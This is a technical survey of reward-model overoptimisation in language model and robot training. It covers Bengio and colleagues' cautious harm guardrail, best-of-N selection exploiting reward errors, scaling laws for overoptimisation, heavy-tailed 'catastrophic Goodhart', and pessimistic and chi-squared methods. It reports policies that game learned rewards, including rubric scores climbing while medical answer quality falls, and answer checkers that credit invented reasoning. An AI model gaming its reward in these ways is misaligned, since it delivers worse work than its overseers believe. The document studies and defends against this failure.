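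The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. In the machine example, the theory that the machine has a defect has a probability of 10% and the combined probability is 100%, so the theory is kept if α is 0.1 or less. With α = 0.05, the bound is 4.1%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the machine. With α = 0.2, only the favourable theory is left, so the bound is 0.1% and the guardrail allows the machine.

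If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's posterior probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If it doesn't fall that far, it stays above α, and since all the probabilities add up to at most 1, the true theory always passes the test. The data needn't be independent, so the result also covers an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

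This guarantee can require extreme caution. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior probability of one in twenty thousand could block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with 1,024 possible reward rules, running 10,000 games for each guardrail. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. On this evidence, the cautious bound clearly improves on the average only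 when α is so small that the agent earns little reward.

More worryingly, when α was large, the bound usually underestimated the probability of harm from actions whose true probability of harm was 50%. Over all actions, it was at or above the true probability more often than the theorem promised, but the overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions, where they mattered less.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted a risk of up to 10% per action. If each of the 25 actions carried a 10% risk, the probability of at least one explosion would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Keeping the risk over the whole game below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action. The limit per action must therefore depend on how many actions the agent will take.

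The theorem also assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. Even if it is, evidence may never identify it. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when sensors record harm make the same predictions as long as the sensors work. A small enough α keeps both in the set, so the guardrail can still block tampering with the sensors if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

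Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems and suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless ways to act. Finding the most pessimistic plausible theory for every action would take too much computation in realistic settings, so they expect neural networks to approximate it. An agent could then learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates.

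## How harder optimisation exploits reward errors

An agent can find a reward model's mistakes without looking for them. A response can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it, so any search for high scores also finds overrated responses, and a wider search finds rarer and worse ones.

Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, but the learned reward ranks bad responses above all others. Best-of-10 returns a bad response about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time, because the chance that none of the 1,000 candidates is bad is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To see the effect on the true reward, suppose also that a bad response has a true reward of −5 but a learned reward of 10, and that the learned reward is exactly right for all other responses, whose rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

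| N | Chance of returning a bad response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

The true reward peaks at an N of about 50 and then collapses, while the learned reward keeps rising. Yet on the reference policy's responses, the learned reward is off by only 0.015 on average and orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly.

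Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so it can raise the average error at most N-fold. If the average error starts at 0.015, the limit is 0.15 for N = 10, but 15 for N = 1,000, which is too high to be useful. Any fixed N is safe if the average error is low enough, but no average error above zero is low enough for every N.

The example also assumes that each response's error is fixed and that errors are spread evenly through the search. Real reward models tend to be less accurate on the responses that a strong search finds. As Wang, Tian and colleagues explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation moves a policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial signs of quality can dominate the scores of these responses.

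### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the response people preferred above the other. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model in turn stood in for the true reward while the other nine served as learned rewards, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared a policy optimised for the learned reward with one optimised for the stand-in true reward.

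The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and the resulting performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. The most informative test comparisons were between middling and poor responses for best-of-N, but between good and middling ones for PPO, probably because PPO optimises harder and ends up among better responses, where the reward model needs to be accurate.

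Accuracy also ignores how far apart a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found in experiments that the variance of the scores given to the initial policy's responses strongly predicted how much reward rose during training, while accuracy alone sometimes did not.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Collecting enough human judgments to trace the whole curve would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

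The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gain:

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the KL-penalised objective. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

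The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when N is about 1,400 and returns to zero when N is about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy because each training step starts from the previous step's policy. The reinforcement learning formula returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

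KL divergence is nevertheless a poor way to compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence to reach the same gold reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calculates the highest average reward any policy can reach at a given divergence. In its tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO and two other training algorithms fell well short. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

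β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold reward peaked higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed where the peak occurred. The larger policy gained less because it started out better, but the proxy overestimated its gold reward by about the same amount.

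A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The policy settled at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence stayed the same. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding could depend on their training settings.

Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If a proxy's errors are independent, normally distributed noise, the optimizer's curse makes the chosen option's proxy score too high, but a higher proxy score still means a higher true reward on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the "extremal" kind of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding extra length even when it no longer helps.

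The pattern also appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these algorithms' results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, studied the start of the curve using human ratings instead of a gold model. They prove that for a small KL divergence K, reweighting responses towards high proxy scores changes human-rated quality by about A√K + BK, which has the same shape as the best-of-N formula. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. The BK term often bends the curve, and B depends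 on how good the responses with extreme proxy scores are.

Choi and colleagues estimated both numbers from 30% of the rated summaries, translations and stories, and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than with A alone. But they tested divergences only up to 0.10, and even best-of-2 can reach 0.19. In a small training experiment, the policy gained about half as much as ideal reweighting would have at the same divergence.

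### How much optimisation the data can support

If overoptimisation comes from having too little data, developers should be able to optimise harder when they have more. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the largest achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the most that the policy may diverge from the reference policy.

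They derive it from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant, and the reference policy chooses among these without knowing their rewards. Whoever picks the pairs to compare doesn't know the rewards or the prompt either. In this model, no method can gain more than

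σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof bounds the gain twice, first by the budget and then by the data.

For the budget, take any positive number t. A standard inequality limits the average of t × (reward − μ) under the new policy to K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t × (reward − μ)) under the reference policy. For normal rewards that logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

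The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the best KL-penalised policy gains exactly this much when it optimises a normally distributed true reward.

The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of the relevant compared responses, or an uncompared one if they are all below average. The same algebra, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

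Suppose σ is 1 and p is 1%. Then 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.90 and a million allow 4.45, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only 14%. With a KL budget of 2, the gain can't exceed 2 however much data there is.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons and a suitable learned reward can reach this limit up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels. Their learned reward is the posterior mean, so every policy's average learned reward equals its average true reward, as in the earlier result about averaging over the posterior. A larger budget can therefore stop helping but can't do harm. The danger of a large budget comes from the difference between a fitted network and a posterior mean.

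To test the formula, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, either selecting by best-of-N or reweighting the responses as an ideal KL-penalised policy would. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation.

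With the smallest proxy, noise-free labels and best-of-N, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. Across all settings, √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The formula still fit well even though the gold rewards were skewed rather than normal in the four prompts examined.

These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M explained 99.0% in the first setting and did slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests did favour the square root for the larger proxies with noise-free labels.

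The formula implies that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). A larger budget risks overoptimisation, and a smaller one wastes data. Since p is unknown in practice, the rule can be used to work out how much the budget should grow, but not how large it should be. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which for best-of-N means about ten times as many candidates. The fits test the height of the peak, not whether it occurs at this budget. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

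### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL-penalised solution gives each response a weight proportional to exp(reward/β), where β again sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Overrating a response by 2 therefore multiplies its weight by 7.4 when β = 1 and by 55 when β = 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the loss from using a proxy can grow exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β. Whether the penalty still protects the true reward depends on how quickly overestimates become rarer as they get larger.

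Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call errors heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than every exponential curve. Suppose the probability of a learned score above x is 1/x³ for large x, and that these scores are due to error. A new policy gives responses with scores above 10,000 a total probability of 0.1% and otherwise behaves almost exactly as before. Its average learned reward rises by about 10 or more. Under the reference policy, such responses have a probability of 10⁻¹², so the KL divergence is only about

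0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02.

Using scores above a million, which have a total probability of 0.001%, produces the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed learned reward, some policy has an average learned reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays at about the reference policy's level, because almost all of the responses are the same as the reference policy's. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

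The same trick requires a large divergence when scores are normally distributed. Raising the average by 10 with scores above 100 would take a divergence of about 500, and a higher threshold would require even more. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

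They state this for all light-tailed errors, but it holds only if the errors have tails thinner than an exponential distribution's. Suppose the probability of an error above x is e⁻ˣ, and the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As β falls towards 1, the average error grows without limit, while the average true reward approaches 1. For β of 1 or less, no best policy exists.

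Independence matters as well. In another of their examples, true rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned reward is exact for responses worth more than 1 or less than −1, but for those in between it adds noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses that were lucky with the noise. As the score required for selection rises, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 1 and stops there. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but responses close to 1 need the least luck.)

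Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. On 16,000 sequences written by a language model, which resemble real use more closely, the larger model's scores also looked roughly normal.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, and a stronger search might find worse cases. If the errors are light-tailed, the fall that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true reward, because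 the features that a proxy overrates are often ones that people dislike.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately made a proxy heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This keeps all responses in the same order, so the proxy's accuracy doesn't change. When they trained a language model on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, the reward according to a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed.

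A penalty based on the Rényi divergence gave steadier results. It penalises large increases in the probability of a rare response more heavily than a KL penalty does. In one version, a response's weight grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. A response 10 above the threshold therefore gets ten times the weight of one that is 1 above, whereas a KL penalty with β = 1 would give it about 8,100 times the weight.

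Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so raising them to a power doesn't change which response it picks. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, the average learned reward under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N. This limits how fast the learned reward grows, but the one bad response in 1,000 can still lower the true reward.

### Overoptimisation in current training

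Rewards with a fixed maximum can't be heavy-tailed, but developers can still overoptimise them. One increasingly common kind uses a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one and combines into a score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) follows a model during training on medical rubrics and measures its true reward on a separate medical benchmark. The rubric and benchmark scores both rose until about step 240, when the benchmark score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the benchmark score had fallen, while the rubric score had climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak.

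In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 5 points higher on covering what a good answer should include after training on medical consultations. Its score for appropriateness, which was not part of the training reward, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. Two judge models that saw the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them.

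In the same experiment, the judge's errors also grew during training. Before training, a judge from the same family as the one that supplied the reward passed answers on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria where a judge from another family did not. After training, it did so on nearly half. Checking the training judge on the original model's answers would therefore have greatly understated its errors on the trained model's answers.

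Some developers respond by limiting how much they optimise a learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes a policy whose score on a learned helpfulness reward rose while its complex reasoning got worse. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used automatic rules, such as checking answers and running code, for its large-scale training on reasoning, and added learned preference rewards only in the last stage. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that an automatic checker that tests only the final answer gives the same score to a careful derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

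## Rewards learned from thin data, and pessimistic planning

How far a search can exploit a reward model's errors depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses a policy would choose. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) measure coverage for data consisting of comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy. They divide each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, then average this ratio over the new policy's responses. This average is the coverage coefficient C, and higher values mean poorer coverage. C is 1 if the two policies agree, and 100 if the new policy chooses only among responses that make up 1% of the reference policy's output and keeps their relative frequencies.

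A method that simply maximises estimated reward generally needs data that cover every policy it might choose, because any poorly covered policy could look best by mistake. Pessimistic methods instead score each policy by a low but plausible value of its reward. This gives poorly covered policies low scores, so the method chooses one only if its estimated reward is high enough to offset the uncertainty. Pessimistic methods therefore need good coverage of only one good policy.

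### One misleading comparison

Zhu and colleagues constructed a four-option problem that shows the difference. Suppose that citing an unreliable source changes an answer's true reward by −1, and adding a summary changes it by +0.1. The best answer has a summary and no unreliable source.

All but one of the n comparisons in the data are between an answer with both features and an answer with only the source, so they measure the value of a summary precisely. The remaining one is between an answer with only the source and an answer with neither. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers the answer with the source with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

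If that happens, maximum likelihood gives the source the highest value that the model allows, which is about 1.4. The system then picks an answer with the source and loses at least 1.0. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, however large n is, because the extra comparisons carry no information about the source. (Zhu and colleagues prove a looser limit of 0.1.)

Their pessimistic method works as follows:

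1. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood.
2. Collect all the reward functions that are close enough to the fitted one to remain plausible. The permitted distance is small for features that the data compare often and large for the others.
3. Score each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, relative to a fixed baseline.
4. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

The table shows the scores after about 10,000 comparisons if the lone comparison is misleading. The baseline is the answer with neither feature. "Plausible" means within two standard errors and inside the model's limits.

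| Answer | True reward | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Lowest plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and summary | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| Source only | −1.0 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The pessimistic method picks the best answer, even though no judge compared it with anything. The data cover that answer because they measure its only feature well. The uncertainty about that feature shrinks as 1/√n, and Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method's loss shrinks at least that fast. They also prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case, apart from constant factors. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic method's loss fell towards zero. The maximum-likelihood policy's loss did not, although the fitted reward kept getting more accurate on the kinds of comparison in the data.

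Averaging over a posterior wouldn't have prevented the failure. If a planner's prior makes the source equally likely to help or harm, one win makes "help" more likely, so a planner that maximises the posterior mean would also choose the source. That choice does well on average across many problems if the prior is accurate. Zhu and colleagues instead want a method that works in every problem of a certain kind, including those where that choice turns out badly.

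The choice of baseline affects what a pessimistic method picks. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, the most common option in the data. Here that is the source-only answer, which appears in every comparison. Relative to this baseline, the data show clearly that adding a summary is a small improvement, but not whether removing the source helps or harms. A pessimistic method would therefore keep the source and lose 1.0, even if the lone comparison gave the correct result. A safer baseline is an option the designers already know is acceptable.

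The method also doesn't apply directly to a neural network. When the reward isn't linear in known features, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that doesn't vanish with more data.

### How much error a policy can pick up

A short calculation shows how coverage limits the damage in general. Let e be the learned reward minus the true reward of a response, and let w be the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Moving to the new policy produces a predicted gain, according to the learned reward, and a true gain. Their difference is the change in the average error:

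predicted gain − true gain = average of (w − 1) × (e − mean of e),

where both averages are over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. So

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σ × s.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors under the reference policy, and s is the square root of the average of (w − 1)². The quantity s² is called the chi-squared divergence and equals C − 1. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) proves the bound in this form. An error shared by every response drops out because it doesn't affect the choice. The bound is exact if the learned reward overrates responses in proportion to w − 1, so no smaller bound can hold for all errors with the same σ.

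For best-of-N, s² is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2, so the worst-case error grows like √N. In the earlier example, one response in 1,000 is bad but has a learned reward of 10 instead of −5, so the errors have a standard deviation of 0.47.

| N | Distance s | Bound on the gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 10.6 | 9.5 |

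The bound is loose at first but nearly exact at N = 1,000, because by then the search mostly returns overrated responses.

### Best-of-N and a search that levels off

The bound explains half of the main result in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. In that paper, Huang, Block and colleagues compare best-of-N with any better policy whose coverage coefficient is C. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, and once N is large enough compared with C, the regret is at most

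C/N + ε√N.

The term C/N covers the risk that none of the N candidates is good, which falls as the system draws more of them. The term ε√N is the error that selection can pick up. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the terms are:

| N | C/N | ε√N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best N is about 86, but finding it requires knowing C and ε, which may differ from prompt to prompt. Even at that N, best-of-N can have regret of order ε^(2/3). Huang, Block and colleagues show that the lowest achievable regret in the worst case is of order ε√C, or 0.02 in this example. The limit exists because some good and bad responses can't be told apart using a learned reward with a given error.

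Best-of-N falls short because N does two jobs: it sets how many responses the system considers and also how strongly the system trusts the learned reward. The alternative that Huang, Block and colleagues propose gives the second job to a separate number β. It aims for a policy that maximises the average learned reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. That policy multiplies each response's reference probability by

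w = max(0, (learned reward − λ)/β),

where the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response below the threshold gets no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.

To sample from this policy, the system draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a batch of responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns a fresh draw from the reference policy.

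With more samples, the procedure gets closer to one fixed policy, whereas best-of-N keeps moving towards the highest-scoring possible response. For any β, the regret stays below a level of order ε√C + βC + ε²/β once N is large enough. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal and gives the best achievable order. If performance starts out better than the guarantee, it can fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. The designers still have to choose β, and a β close to zero brings back the original problem.

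Huang, Block and colleagues ran experiments on mathematics and chemistry questions, using four base models and four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They generated 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from them. For the base model Phi-3-Mini, they compared best-of-8,192 with the pessimistic method at its best β. On grade-school mathematics with the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, and trailed by less than one point in the other four.

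Most of these differences were within the margin of error, and tuning β but not N favours the pessimistic method. Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that the tasks also suited best-of-N. If every answer is either right or wrong, the best policy raises the probability of all correct answers by the same factor. The C/N term then falls exponentially with N rather than as 1/N, and a well-chosen N is close to optimal. They expect larger differences where quality comes in degrees, as with the steps of a proof, but leave that to future work.

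*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) supports pessimism in a simpler model, where rewards are linear in normally distributed features. It proves that a suitably chosen pessimistic score selects strictly better responses than best-of-N does.

### Why a KL penalty can fall short

The worst-case error depends on the coverage coefficient, which averages w over the new policy's responses, whereas the KL divergence averages log w. A response that the new policy makes 1,000 times as likely counts as 1,000 in the coverage coefficient but only 6.9 in the KL divergence. A policy can therefore stay within a modest KL budget while relying on responses that hardly appear in the data.

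In the example with one bad response in 1,000, the KL-penalised policy with β = 1 multiplies the weight of a bad response by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and returns a bad response 93% of the time. The chi-squared policy with β = 1 makes a bad response 11 times as likely and returns one 1.1% of the time. The two values of β are on different scales, so a fair comparison uses the best β for each policy. The average true reward is then about 0.2 for the KL-penalised policy and about 1.3 for the chi-squared policy. Best-of-50 does better than both, with an average of 1.9, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

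Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that optimising a fitted reward with a KL penalty can miss the best guarantee, whatever the penalty's weight β. This is compatible with the guarantees for plain estimates under a KL penalty, because those contain a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The KL-penalised policy can also be harder to sample from. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, rejection sampling can take about 22,000 draws for the KL-penalised policy and about 10 for the chi-squared policy, ignoring logarithmic factors.

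The same idea works during training. Overoptimisation on a fixed dataset could happen because the data contain too little information or because the usual algorithms use it badly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the algorithms are at least partly responsible. They add a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimisation, a popular direct alignment algorithm, by changing one line. With this penalty, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data cover a single good policy. Adding ordinary imitation of the reference policy's responses, which other researchers had proposed, doesn't achieve this in general. The guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, they prove that covering one good policy is no longer enough.

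### Robots that search against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose studied the problem in simulated robots that plan as they move. At each step, the planner starts from a plan suggested by a policy that imitates earlier behaviour. It makes 256 noisy copies of this plan, each 20 steps long, and scores them with a learned reward. It then averages the copies, weighting each in proportion to exp(score/λ), and carries out the first action of the average. Lowering the temperature λ makes the planner optimise the learned reward harder. The planner predicts the results of its actions with the exact simulator, so errors in a model of the world can't explain its failures.

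Two tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, involved robots that run, and each had 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons. In others, a robot arm opened a drawer or slid a plate, and the comparisons came from a noisy artificial judge or from the two researchers, who compared video clips without knowing their true ranking. The table gives average true returns.

| Task and labels | Starting policy | Hard search, true reward | Gentle search, learned reward | Hard search, learned reward |
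|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 artificial | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate, 500 artificial | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

In every row, hard search against the learned reward did worse than running the starting policy. The largest drop was 76%, with the human drawer labels. Under hard search, the arm opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the starting policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. Hopper is a special case, because hard search also hurt with the true reward. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and the robot often fell over later than that.

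The learned rewards looked accurate by the usual test, predicting between 75% and 97% of held-out comparisons correctly. The best-scoring reward, at 97%, was trained on human drawer labels, but with it the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. Bakshi and Bose trace this failure to the omission of 55 of the 300 pairs, which the person had called too close to judge. When they ordered all the pairs by true return, or dropped 55 pairs at random, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs the person had decided, hard search never opened the drawer, even with perfect labels. A planner chooses among similar plans, so its reward must rank close pairs correctly.

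The outcome depended on how well the learned reward ranked the planner's own proposals. The reward trained on 500 artificial drawer labels had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its correlation with true return across the proposals was only 0.07. On Hopper the correlation was 0.66, even though the learned reward tracked the true reward poorly on the labelled data. Bakshi and Bose used these correlations to predict the initial rate at which true return would change as search got stronger, and their predictions were within 6% of the measured rate in 11 of 13 settings.

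More data sometimes fixed the problem. With 2,000 artificial labels, hard search scored 948 on the drawer task, above the starting policy, but still only 319 on the plate task. On a window-opening task, search helped with every amount of data tested. The failures also persisted when the planner used a learned model of the world. A reward model that worked from camera images was about as accurate on held-out pairs as the original, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

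### When a planner can certify a gain

Suppose a planner knows only that its errors have a standard deviation of at most σ across the proposals. By the change-of-measure bound, the true gain it can guarantee is

predicted gain − σs.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the learned scores. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits the predicted gain to τs. If σ is τ or more, the guarantee can't be positive, and the best the planner can do is weight all proposals equally. If σ is smaller than τ, some amount of search is guaranteed to help. Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from chi-squared weights, with the planner searching harder until λ × s falls to σ.

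With τ = 2 and σ = 1.5, a small move of s = 0.4 guarantees a gain of about 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Picking the best of 256 plans means s ≈ 16. If the scores are roughly normal, the predicted gain is about 5.6, but the error could be as large as 24. The guarantee for picking the best plan gets worse without limit as the number of plans grows.

The units of a learned reward are arbitrary, so σ and τ need a common scale. Once the true returns are rescaled to fit the learned scores as closely as possible, a planner can certify a gain exactly when learned and true returns are positively correlated across its proposals.

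Bakshi and Bose tested the rule at 2,042 states and gave it the true error spread. The rule never lost, and its average gain was between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations of true return. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in 10 of the 13 settings, but at its worst state in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

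In practice the planner doesn't know the error spread, so Bakshi and Bose estimate it. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and the planner counts the share c that the learned reward puts in the same order. Assuming roughly normal scores, the correlation is

ρ = sin(π × (c − ½)),

and the error spread is τ√(1 − ρ²). If the two agree on 75% of pairs, ρ is 0.71 and σ is 0.71τ. At 60%, ρ is 0.31 and σ is 0.95τ, so the planner barely searches. At 50% or less it doesn't search at all.

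With 100 pairs ranked by true return, this calibrated rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate. It kept 94% and 86% of the starting policy's return, while hard search with the same learned rewards kept 68% and 32%. With the human drawer labels, it did not search. The rule was therefore the safest planner Bakshi and Bose tested, but the robot would have done better on these tasks without planning. Part of the shortfall comes from averaging noisy plans, which lowers the return even when the planner ignores the learned reward.

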